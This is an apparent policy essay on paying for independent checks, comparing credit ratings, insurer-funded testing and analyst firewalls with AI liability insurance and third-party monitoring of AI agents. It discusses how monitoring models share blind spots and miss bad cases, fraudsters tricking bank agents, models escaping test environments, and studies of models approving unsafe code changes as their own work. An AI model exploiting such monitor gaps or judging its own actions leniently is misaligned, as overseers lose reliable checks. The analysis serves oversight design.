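The big agencies gave up investor-paid ratings, even though these may have been at least as good as issuer-paid ones. A common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share the agencies' rating manuals instead of buying them, which economists call free-riding. Suppose a thorough rating costs $100,000 and saves each of 50 funds $10,000. The funds would save $500,000 in total, but each does best if the others pay. If only five subscribe, and none pays more than the $10,000 it saves, the agency collects at most $50,000, which doesn't cover the cost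 of a thorough rating.

*Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) models the trade-off. A firm wants money for a project that may be good or bad, and nobody knows which. A rating agency can investigate, and its verdict is correct with probability ½ + e, where e is its effort, on a scale from 0 to ½. Effort is costly and nobody else can observe it, so an agency paid a flat fee could simply guess. Its reward therefore has to depend on how its ratings turn out. For example, it might be paid only when it gives a high rating and the project then succeeds. In practice, it might charge more in later years if its ratings prove accurate.

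In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, a rating agency works harder when it expects to earn more. A firm that could raise the money without a rating won't pay much for one, so ratings ordered by firms involve less effort and more mistakes. Investors get more accurate ratings, but they also order them for projects so promising that the rating isn't worth its cost, so the total benefit can be higher or lower than when the firm orders the rating. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh add that free-riding could make the investor-paid market collapse. Their model leaves out firms that shop among agencies for the best rating, and including them would probably make the case for having firms pay look worse.

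*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) also concludes that investor-pays is efficient only if somebody solves the free-rider problem. *Alternatives for issuer-paid credit rating agencies* (Bongaerts, 2014) finds that investor-paid agencies generally can't survive competition with issuer-paid ones. In the same model, agencies that invest their own money in the bonds they rate attract little demand, because issuers prefer an agency that caters to them.

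A good argument for making insurers' checks compulsory is that an AI provider that could choose between a lenient auditor and an insurer with its own money at stake would tend to choose the auditor. If checks relied on voluntary payments from users, free-riding would also be severe, because a verdict on a provider would be useful to millions of people and nobody would need to pay once anyone published it. A compulsory charge on every customer's bill would solve this, but it would turn the remedy into a common fund financed by users.

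### Investors who want a high grade

Investors don't always want accurate ratings. An investor who owns a bond gains if its rating goes up, and one who has bet against the company gains if the rating goes down. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that on at least three occasions Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst of Egan-Jones, received information about which way a client had bet. That doesn't show that he changed a rating because of it.

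Regulation gives some investors a stronger motive to want high ratings. American life insurers must hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) reports that in the middle of the last decade, an insurer needed about $0.40 of capital for every $100 of bonds in the safest class, but $4.60 in the first class below investment grade. Insurers therefore benefited most from bonds that paid as much interest as risky ones but were rated safe.

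Fazeli found that from 2013 to 2015 Egan-Jones rated higher-yielding bonds better than otherwise similar bonds with lower yields. The pattern was strongest near the investment-grade cutoff, and Moody's ratings didn't show it. The study is an early draft, and high yields can also reflect how hard a bond is to sell.

The most detailed evidence concerns private-letter ratings. *Market Knows Best* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, defines these as ratings disclosed only to the paying investor. Until 2021, bonds rated AAA and A− both required insurers to hold 0.39% in capital, which gave insurers a reason to buy the riskier A− bonds. That year, regulators replaced the insurers' six capital charges for bonds with twenty, including 0.16% for AAA and 1.02% for A−.

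Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, calculated how much the new charges would have cost each insurer on the bonds it already held. The insurers facing the highest costs then moved further into privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. A one-standard-deviation increase in this exposure was associated with a rise of 0.77 percentage points in the privately rated share of an insurer's bonds, about half the earlier average of 1.57%. Before the reform, trends had not differed between more and less exposed insurers.

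Private ratings were also more generous. When a company had both privately and publicly rated bonds in the same quarter, the private rating lowered the capital charge by about 1.9 percentage points. Yet privately rated bonds yielded about 95 basis points more than publicly rated bonds with the same rating, which suggests investors considered them riskier. After Gschossmann and colleagues corrected for the inflated ratings, about half of the reform's apparent reduction in risk disappeared.

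A Columbia Business School study of actual losses reached a similar conclusion. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reports that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to incur a credit loss as publicly rated debt with the same grade. Life insurers held $481 billion of privately rated assets at the end of 2025. Institutional Investor reports that when bonds moved from the regulator's own assessment to a private rating, upgrades outnumbered downgrades by more than four to one.

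The rating agencies dispute this. KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, which along with Egan-Jones supply most of these ratings, told the newspaper that they apply the same standards to public and private ratings. Morningstar also objected that the study treats all the agencies as one group, which is a fair complaint, though Morningstar has a commercial interest in defending its ratings. *Market Knows Best* is probably the best guide to the size of the problem. It estimates that privately rated bonds carry extra risk equivalent to three rating notches, but attributes a substantial part of this to the difficulty of selling them rather than to hidden default risk.

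The life insurers bought the ratings and would lose money if the bonds defaulted, but they preferred inflated ratings. A higher rating lowers an insurer's capital charge immediately, while a default may come years later and part of the loss may fall on policyholders. Payers who bear losses from an inaccurate verdict want accuracy only if those losses exceed what they gain from the inaccuracy.

### The case for compulsory AI insurance

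In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) proposes that insurers do the job that recent laws and bills give to IVOs. Every frontier developer would have to carry liability insurance. The insurer would examine the developer, set conditions and pay for the harm the developer caused, up to the policy's limit.

Weil starts from the familiar objection that developers will shop for lenient IVOs. The usual answer is that the government can revoke the licenses of lenient IVOs, but Weil replies that a government expert enough to do this well would hardly need IVOs. This overstates the expertise needed, because inspecting a sample of audits, as the PCAOB does, takes far fewer experts than doing all of them.

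The central claim is that insurers have a financial reason to price risk accurately, since they lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose clients if they charge too much. They also have a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to demand fixes, because they remain exposed to losses for as long as the policy runs. Weil offers two main precedents.

The first is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil argues that the tests remain rigorous because the person who buys a toaster is usually the one it might burn, whereas much of the harm from AI falls on outsiders. The point about outsiders is persuasive, but UL is weak evidence for relying on insurers,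 since its mark has stayed trusted even though manufacturers pay. Customers' caution, building codes and retailers that insist on certified products may help explain that trust.

The second is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to crash-test cars and rate how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Nearly every American state requires car owners to insure against harm to others, so insurers pay when a car hits someone. These insurers sell policies to drivers, so a carmaker can't respond to a bad rating by taking its premiums to another insurer. An AI developer could under Weil's plan, because it would choose and pay its own insurer.

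| Checker | Who pays it | Who loses if it is too lenient | Can the checked party take its money elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL in its early decades, by Weil's account | Fire insurers | Fire insurers | No |
| UL today | Manufacturers | Mostly the product's buyers | Yes |
| Crash-test institute | Car insurers | Car insurers and people in crashes | No |
| IVO | The AI developer | Victims, and the IVO if it loses its license | Yes |
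| Weil's liability insurer | The AI developer | The insurer up to the policy limit, then victims | Yes |

An insurer's incentive to be strict therefore depends on how much it would pay in claims. Suppose, as before, that an insurer expects $10 million from a developer and a strict verdict adds a 30% chance of losing it, so being strict costs the insurer $3 million on average. The insurer then finds a flaw that adds two percentage points to the chance of a $500 million claim. Ignoring the flaw would cost $10 million on average, so the insurer does better by being strict. If the policy covers only $100 million, ignoring the flaw costs $2 million on average, and the insurer does better by being lenient. The minimum cover that lawmakers choose would matter as much as the decision to require insurance.

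An insurer can also cover an AI system despite a flaw and charge a higher premium. This gives the developer a reason to fix the flaw, but the developer can choose to pay instead. That may be acceptable when money can compensate the victims.

Weil also argues that the government's job would become simple, because it would set the minimum cover and apply ordinary solvency rules without having to judge which models are safe. But a regulator can't tell whether an insurer has enough capital for AI claims without some idea of how large and how likely they are. The life insurers' private ratings also show what can happen when solvency rules depend on a measure of risk that insurers can influence.

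Insurers may not offer the cover. Weil points out that they insured satellites before there was any loss history, and that Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. Insurers could base premiums on a model's training compute, test results and uses, and charge secretive developers more. But *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers pulling back from AI and proposes four government interventions to build a market.

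Nuclear power, another of Weil's precedents, needed a lot of government help. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for a reactor accident at $560 million. Private insurers covered $60 million and the government promised the rest.

An insurer also pays only if the developer is legally responsible. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) argues that existing liability law won't be enough, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements without an expert investigation. The Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, but *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) expects conflicts over who pays. Until courts or lawmakers settle this, a premium may reflect the strength of a developer's legal defenses more than the danger of its models. IVOs have an advantage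 here because a government can tell them to check for harms that nobody can sue over.

Insurance scholars disagreed about how well insurers reduce risk before anyone applied the question to AI. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), argue that insurers often have better information than regulators and good reasons to use it. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), argue that insurers reduce risk much less than this theory suggests. Weil partly agrees with the skeptics, warning that bearing risk is "necessary for good verification, but it is not sufficient". The insurer also needs enough capital, and the developer must still bear part of each loss.

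### Catastrophes too large to insure

Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme catastrophes. An insurer with $2 billion can lose no more than that, whether a disaster costs $3 billion or $3 trillion. If a flaw adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $3 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $300 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $200,000. For comparison, Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

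Anthropic has also warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurance capacity, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Its insurance didn't fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much more ordinary kind of loss.

Weil proposes several supplements. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe, all of them could owe a share of the damage, and the government could pay part of very large claims, as it would after a terrorist attack. Courts could also award punitive damages after near misses. This last idea is promising because it penalizes developers while they can still pay, though someone would first have to learn of the near miss and sue.

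Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of agents, would mostly reduce catastrophic risk too. This is plausible for precautions that stop a model from breaking out of a test environment and hacking another company, but less so for a filter that blocks help with pathogens, which inconveniences legitimate biologists and prevents few ordinary claims. If a provider wanted to loosen that filter for a large drug company, its insurer would have little financial reason to object.

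Even rough estimates of catastrophic losses might help. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. But nobody would lose money on a bad estimate, so the exercise would lack the incentive that makes insurance attractive.

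Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose a mutual insurer, which would put AI companies' own money at risk. It would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Companies that share the cost of one another's accidents have a reason to object to a rival's shortcuts, and they understand the technology better than an outside insurer does. But because they would own the insurer that checks them, they could also agree to keep its standards low. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which would presumably gain from a larger market for AI insurance.

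### Who the user is when a provider vets its customers

In the first layer, the paying users are also the people being vetted, so having them pay for an outside checker helps only if they would suffer from weak vetting.

Suppose a bank lets its customers move money through an AI agent, and has to refund $20 million a year that fraudsters trick the agent into sending. An outside service that charges $1 million and stops half of the fraud saves the bank $9 million after its fee. If the service becomes careless, the bank's losses rise and the bank can hire another service. The bank will complain about false alarms, but it can weigh them against losses it bears itself. The bank therefore wants accurate checks, and the people being checked have no influence over the fee.

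The manufacturing group with the €40 million invoice has the opposite interest. If its factory pays 25% tax and the subsidiary 5%, the invoice saves the group €8 million in tax. Suppose the services were largely fictitious, and the tax authority catches one such invoice in twenty and collects the unpaid tax plus an equal penalty. The group then expects to lose only €0.8 million. It would pay extra for a checker that asks few questions, while the public would bear the loss and has no say in who does the checking.

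Liability insurance wouldn't help much with the invoice either, unless the tax authority could recover money from the provider. It could do more where customers' misuse leads to lawsuits against the provider. Under Weil's plan, a major training run or the release of a model's weights would prompt the insurer to reassess the developer. Lawmakers could add changes to a particular customer's safeguards as another trigger, so that a provider would have to tell its insurer before switching off a safeguard for a big client.

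Some outsiders have their own insurers, which may be the most promising payers for the first layer. A cyber insurer pays when criminals break into a policyholder's systems, whichever AI model they used. Like the car insurers that fund crash tests, it has an income that doesn't depend on the companies it would be checking. Cyber insurers could fund a laboratory to plant test cases, as a common fund might. The laboratory would imitate an obvious attacker and measure how long each provider takes to act.

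Free-riding would be the main obstacle. Suppose ten insurers each pay $300 million a year in claims for such attacks, and publishing the results would push providers to improve enough to cut claims by 1%. Together the insurers would save $30 million, well over the $5 million cost of a laboratory. But each would save only $3 million, so none would build it alone, and any that refused to contribute would still benefit. Car insurers solved this problem by jointly funding one institute. For tax fraud, the natural payer is the tax authority, which would have to use public money.

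## Monitoring models run by a third party

Under third-party monitoring, a company or public body that is neither the provider nor the customer would own a monitoring model, write its instructions, run it on customers' traffic and flag prohibited use. This would check real customers, whereas planted test cases show how a provider treats a few invented ones. At least a second copy of each verdict would go to people whose employer doesn't depend on the customer's fees.

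A provider's own filters and monitoring models lack this separation, because the provider's staff set them and review their flags. Some customers buy a monitor to protect the business from its own AI agents, but this doesn't protect outsiders whom the business might harm. A yearly auditor is further removed from the customer, but looks at a sample of old cases. By the time of the audit, the invented manufacturing group's €40 million invoice would already be in its tax return.

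### What exists so far

No provider appears to use a monitor of this kind on its commercial traffic. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the scale of current use. Companies have built parts of it, mostly to settle an argument about privacy.

Many business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. The provider can check each exchange as it happens, but can't tell when several sessions are part of one scheme. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days. It predicted that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and would put its business at risk if competitors didn't follow, according to The Next Web's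 *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

OpenAI didn't follow, and instead previewed a system that looks for patterns across sessions without showing the content to OpenAI staff (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic has since announced its own compromise, designed with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that Anthropic runs the detection, while the customer can store the logs under its own encryption keys.

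Amazon comes closer to being a third party. It resells other companies' models through its Bedrock service, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon stores and processes the retained traffic itself and doesn't share it with the models' developers. But Amazon earns more when customers use the models more, and it is a large investor in Anthropic.

Apollo Research, an AI testing group, sells a monitor directly to businesses. Its *Announcing Watcher Live* describes software that scores the severity of a coding agent's next action from 1 to 10 and blocks the action if the score is above a threshold. LawZero, a nonprofit co-led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a model that only makes predictions and could block other systems' harmful actions. The safety argument in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) covers the risk that this model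 develops hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse by people, which is what a provider vets customers for.

*Auditor in a box*, a forum post with a working prototype, is the proposal closest to the remedy. An open-weight model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read and that produces signed proof of which code it is running. The provider and the customer sign a plan that fixes what the model may look for and what it may report. The provider encrypts its logs so that only the sealed hardware can open them. The hardware rejects any question outside the plan and releases only the agreed output, which can be as little as a yes or a no.

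| System | Who runs the monitor | Who gets the details | Why it isn't an independent check on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Anthropic | The customer | The customer reviews its own conduct |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | OpenAI | The customer | OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon keeps the traffic | Amazon profits from the same usage |
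| Watcher Live | The customer, with Apollo's software | The customer | The customer sets the threshold and can cancel |
| Auditor in a box | Sealed hardware | Whoever the plan names | The customer can refuse to sign the plan |

### Who controls the monitor

To connect the invoice to the payroll, a monitor needs access to several sessions and the files the agent opened, but not to what the client spends. A third party could also keep that figure from the people who review its flags, although a ledger listing many factories would still give them a rough idea of it.

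Deciding who writes the rules is harder. *Auditor in a box* requires the provider and the customer to agree on them, and *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a conference paper on the same approach, requires fresh signatures from both for any change of scope. This protects customers from a provider that might otherwise search their conversations for anything it liked. It also gives the manufacturing group a veto, so the group could refuse to sign if the provider wanted to add backdated agreements to the list. A standard plan that every customer had to accept to use the model would remove the individual veto and keep most of the privacy protection.

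A monitor can block an action or only report it afterwards. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the second arrangement, which AI companies use on their own agents. A monitoring model reads transcripts of finished work, and people examine whatever it flags. Blocking makes sense when harm is immediate and hard to reverse, such as a leak of private data. A questionable invoice can wait for a reviewer, since the tax return isn't due for months and the charge may be lawful. Blocking also exposes whoever runs the monitor to more pressure, because a client whose work is stopped will complain the same day.

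Reporting alone could greatly reduce the penalty needed to deter leniency, if someone checks what the provider does with the reports. In the earlier calculation for the manufacturing group, the chance of discovery was 1%, so the provider was better off being strict only if getting caught being lenient would cost it more than $225 million. Suppose a third-party monitor flags 90% of such cases, and an outside auditor reviews one flag in five and always recognizes leniency. The chance of discovery rises to about 19%, and the penalty needed falls to about $12 million.

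The independence of third-party monitoring depends on who receives the reports. Under Anthropic's new system, alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. That is sensible when the customer is the victim, for instance when criminals have stolen its credentials. It would also work if one employee in the tax department had invented the €40 million scheme alone. But if the finance director approved it, the alert may go to the director's subordinates. OpenAI does learn the type of activity and can use that to decide on enforcement, but a label such as "fraud, medium severity" gives it little evidence to confront a large client with. A third-party monitor should probably send its full report to the provider's safety staff and keep a copy that the provider can't delete, for the auditor.

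If the customer can switch the monitor off, the company that runs it has the original conflict of interest, and it is a smaller company. Apollo estimates that Watcher Live adds 3–5% to the cost of running an agent, which would be $450,000 to $750,000 on the manufacturing group's $15 million a year. Suppose the group pays the monitoring company $600,000 a year for three years and half of that is profit. V, the total profit from the customer, is then $900,000. If raising a serious flag adds a 30% chance that the group cancels, each such flag costs the monitoring company $270,000 on average. With a 1% chance of discovery, the company gains by being lenient unless getting caught would cost it more than $27 million, which is more than many small firms have to lose.

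The customer can get the same result by raising the threshold instead of canceling. Watcher's customers have good reason to set the threshold sensibly, because they want to stop agents from deleting their files. But the same product would be useless for vetting those customers.

A monitoring company that the provider can replace isn't much more independent than one the customer can replace, because the provider also wants to keep the customer. The strongest arrangement would make monitoring a condition of access to the model, have a regulator or common fund appoint the monitoring company for a fixed term, and pay it from a levy on all customers. Neither the provider nor the customer could then punish the monitoring company for flagging the customer's activity.

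### Shared blind spots

Even a monitor that nobody can dismiss may miss whatever the provider's own monitor missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who proposed grading audits partly on shared technology, describe this with a common-cause model, which reliability engineers use for backup systems that fail together.

Let g be the chance that a bad case falls into a blind spot common to all the monitors, so that every one of them misses it. Outside the blind spot, each monitor misses a case with probability r, independently of the others. One monitor's total miss rate is

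p = g + (1 − g) × r

and the chance that k monitors all miss the same case is

g + (1 − g) × r^k

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but g stays constant, so adding monitors cannot push the miss rate below g.

To estimate g, Ghanem and Al-Bander use a measured panel of models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and had them decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Under a standard formula, n votes are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) independent votes, so the nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.18. At that correlation, an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

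Ghanem and Al-Bander round Kohli's result to two votes, assume that each monitor misses 10% of bad cases, and get a floor of 4.6%, which they note is the highest floor consistent with the data. Another statistical model fits the same two numbers without any floor. In it, some cases are harder than others for every monitor, but none is impossible, so each extra monitor catches a few more.

| Monitors | All miss, if errors are unrelated | All miss, with a common blind spot | All miss, if cases vary in difficulty |
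|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.2% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Kohli's results allow a rough test of the two models. With the panel's average error rate of 32% and correlation of 0.39, all nine judges would be wrong on about 16% of items under the blind-spot model and about 5% under the difficulty model. The actual figure was 5.1%. Extra monitors may therefore help more than the blind-spot model suggests. But even under the difficulty model, nine monitors would only match two unrelated ones, and a customer would have to pay for all nine.

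### How often models make the same mistakes

Buying monitoring models from different companies does little to prevent shared errors. In Kohli's panel of nine model judges, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between two models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all made up of models from different companies. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been. The whole panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between four and six independent votes on the same kinds of task, but that estimate came from pooled answers rather than from tracking individuals.

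Newer models seem more prone to making the same errors as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance, and their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. On a set of questions about safety, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation between their errors rose to 0.60. An earlier and much larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more accurate models had more similar errors.

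These are mostly tests of language and answer quality, but the manufacturing group's invoice raises a legal question. The closest evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, even though 98% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

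A different kind of checker may help more than another model of the same kind. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models raised its value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed panel beat the three best frontier models on the safety questions but not on the general ones. An ordinary program uses no model, so it can't share one with the agent it checks. It could compare the date on the service agreement with the date on which the agent created the file and would catch the backdating every time, but it couldn't check whether anyone had performed the services.

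Models may also judge their own work more leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code changes, either in a fresh conversation or right after producing them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe change when the change appeared as its own earlier work. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when another model had written the change, and simply telling a model that it was the author had little effect.

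A provider can avoid most of this by starting a fresh conversation for each review, so it is a weak argument for bringing in a third party. The evidence for favoritism is also weaker than it first appeared. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of models preferring their own answers and found that ordinary uncertainty about hard questions explained 90% of the measured preference on average.

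Shared errors weaken a third party's monitor much less as a check on leniency than as a check on honest mistakes. Suppose the provider and the third party each run a monitor that misses 10% of bad cases, and both miss 4.9%, as in the table. The third party's monitor then catches only about half of the bad cases the provider's monitor missed. But it catches 94% of those the provider's monitor flagged, which include any that provider staff then dropped to please a client. If the concern is that client payments make the provider lenient, a separately owned monitor helps even if it uses much the same technology. A monitor meant to catch the provider's honest misses also needs to use different technology.

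### Confidentiality, false alarms and a new conflict

The manufacturing group would have to let another company read its payroll and ledger. Customers told Anthropic that adding a data vendor is a lot of work because they have to notify their own customers and update contracts. Stored logs can also end up in court. According to Axoflow, which sells data-handling software, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with users' identities removed, and a second judge upheld the order two months later.

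Sealed hardware reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The security firm Trail of Bits examined a WhatsApp feature that runs AI on private messages inside such hardware, and found several flaws that broke its privacy protections, all of which Meta fixed (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a more basic problem is that outsiders can't easily inspect the hardware itself. The *Auditor in a box* prototype isn't secure yet either, because it lets anyone sign in as both parties.

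Legal privilege, the right to keep a lawyer's advice out of court, is a more serious problem. The agent may have read a memo by the group's lawyers about the €40 million. If a monitoring company also reads it, the tax authority could argue that the group has waived its privilege. Exempting privileged files from monitoring would solve this, but it would exclude some of the most relevant documents, and someone other than the group would have to decide which files qualify. Lawmakers could instead specify that automated monitoring doesn't waive privilege.

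The delay from automated monitoring looks manageable. Watcher Live adds 6–8% to an agent's running time, because simple rules settle 55% of actions and a cheap model passes only about 6% on to an expensive one. In Apollo's own tests, it caught 93% of the most serious failures and blocked no harmless actions. Judging whether a management fee is genuine would take longer than judging whether a command deletes a database, and the human reviewer would still need days or weeks.

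False alarms may be the largest running cost. Suppose a client's agents carry out a million tasks a year, 100 of them prohibited. A monitor that misses 10% of the prohibited tasks and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000 produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. If the client adds a second monitor and a flag from either one counts, the two together catch about 95 prohibited tasks. If their false alarms are unrelated, they also produce about 2,000 false flags, so catching five more prohibited tasks takes about 1,000 more reviews. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model leaves out false alarms, which makes extra monitors look better than they are. They acknowledge this and want auditors to publish false-alarm rates alongside detection rates.

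*Auditor in a box* proposes letting a customer appeal a flag it thinks is wrong by supplying more evidence or suggesting a second question whose answer would clear it. The sealed model evaluates either one without showing the data to anyone. The post argues that this can resolve almost any dispute, because a wrongly flagged party has both the evidence and a reason to produce it. That may be true when a product's code name is mistaken for a weapon, but it is too optimistic for the invoice, where the group would submit its lawyers' opinion and the case could remain as doubtful as before.

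A monitoring company can also become dependent on the companies it checks. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* reports that Apollo has tested Anthropic's monitor for coding agents, and Apollo's product Watcher runs by default on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of this is improper, and Apollo doesn't offer to vet customers. But if a regulator appointed it to do so, it would be checking how its suppliers treat businesses that might buy Watcher. LawZero has no shareholders, but The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero hopes to work with AI companies such as Cohere, which would give those companies some influence over it.

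If customers could choose among competing monitors, the monitors would probably become more lenient to win business. In American emissions testing, garages with more competitors passed more cars. Appointing a single monitor for everyone would prevent this, but its blind spots would affect every provider. A regulator could avoid both problems by appointing three companies and assigning each a random third of the large customers. If two flagged one task in 10,000 and the third flagged one in 50,000, chance differences between their customers would probably not explain the gap, and the regulator would know to inspect the third company's work first.

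## Firewalls between sales and safety policy

An outside monitor can flag the manufacturing group's €40 million invoice, but someone on the provider's staff still has to decide what to do about the client. A firewall tries to protect that person from colleagues who want to keep the client happy. A complete firewall has four parts:

- **Reporting lines:** the reviewer's boss isn't responsible for sales.
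- **Pay:** bonuses and promotions don't depend on revenue or on what sales staff think of the reviewer.
- **Communication:** sales staff can't discuss a pending verdict with the reviewer, or can do so only through a compliance officer.
- **Overruling:** only named people outside sales can change a verdict, and they must record why.

A firewall still lets the company sell the client any service. A ban on other services is stricter and lets the company sell the client only the verdict. A full break-up goes further and moves the verdicts to a separately owned company. In the earlier formula, the ban and the break-up reduce the company's own V, the profit it expects from the client, while a firewall reduces only the reviewer's V.

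A ban can't do much when a provider vets its customers, because the provider is selling them the model itself. A break-up would look a lot like third-party monitoring. Of the three remedies, a firewall is the only one a provider could adopt next month without a new law or a new company.

### Stock analysts and investment bankers

In the late 1990s, the banks that earned fees for selling a company's shares also employed the analysts who told investors whether to buy them. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short?*, investigators found that banks often tied analysts' pay to their willingness to play down a stock's risks. A federal court approved a $1.4 billion settlement with ten of the banks in October 2003 (the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*), and two more joined in 2004.

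The settlement included nearly every part of a firewall. Analysts could not report to bankers, and bankers had no say in what analysts were paid or which companies they covered. A chaperone from the legal or compliance department generally had to be present when analysts and bankers talked. The stock exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator adopted looser rules for the whole industry at about the same time.

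Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that analysts then became less likely to recommend buying. Analysts whose bank had business with the company were no longer more likely than others to do so, but they were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations. "Buy" recommendations became more informative, while neutral and negative ones became more common and less informative. Overall, recommendations became less informative. Many brokers had also switched from five grades to three, which may explain some of that decline.

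A later study, described in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017), compared the 12 banks in the settlement with other large banks. It measured each analyst's recommendation against the median for the same stock between 1998 and 2009. Before the settlement, analysts in both groups favored companies that did business with their employer. Afterwards this bias fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks and had disappeared by the end of the period. It stayed strong at the other banks, although the industry-wide rules applied to them too.

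This is the best evidence that a firewall can work, but it doesn't isolate the firewall's effect. The 12 banks had stricter rules than their competitors, but they had also just paid large fines and received terrible publicity. Larocque attributes the difference to the higher expected cost of issuing biased research, which is q × L in the formula. All the remaining bias at the 12 banks came from analysts hired before the settlement. The same firewall covered old and new analysts, so hiring, training or culture must have mattered too. An AI provider that adopted a firewall without fearing punishment might end up like the banks outside the settlement.

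The settlement's rules no longer apply. The SEC consented on December 5, 2025 to ending those that remained (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and the court has since agreed. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, has a newer rule, Rule 2241, that covers the whole industry. Cook, FINRA's chief executive, defends the change in *Time to Move On* and notes that bankers still can't review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and that analysts still can't solicit banking business. The main loss is the requirement that a chaperone be present when analysts and bankers talk. Rule 2241 lets each firm design its own barriers and allows harmless contact (Ropes & Gray, *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks*, 2025).

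Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chair, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that this could make analysts corrupt again. Cook replies that the chaperones hadn't prevented misconduct either. FINRA fined ten banks whose analysts had helped them compete for a role in a planned share offering by the retailer Toys "R" Us. At least seven of the ten banks listed in *Developments in Banking Law* (2015) had signed the settlement, and six of the ten lacked required internal procedures. Cook has a point, but is also defending FINRA's own rule. Larocque's results suggest that an earlier version of the rule did little at banks outside the settlement. Larocque's data end before Rule 2241 took effect in 2015, so the newer rule may work better.

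### Consulting bans and ring-fenced audits

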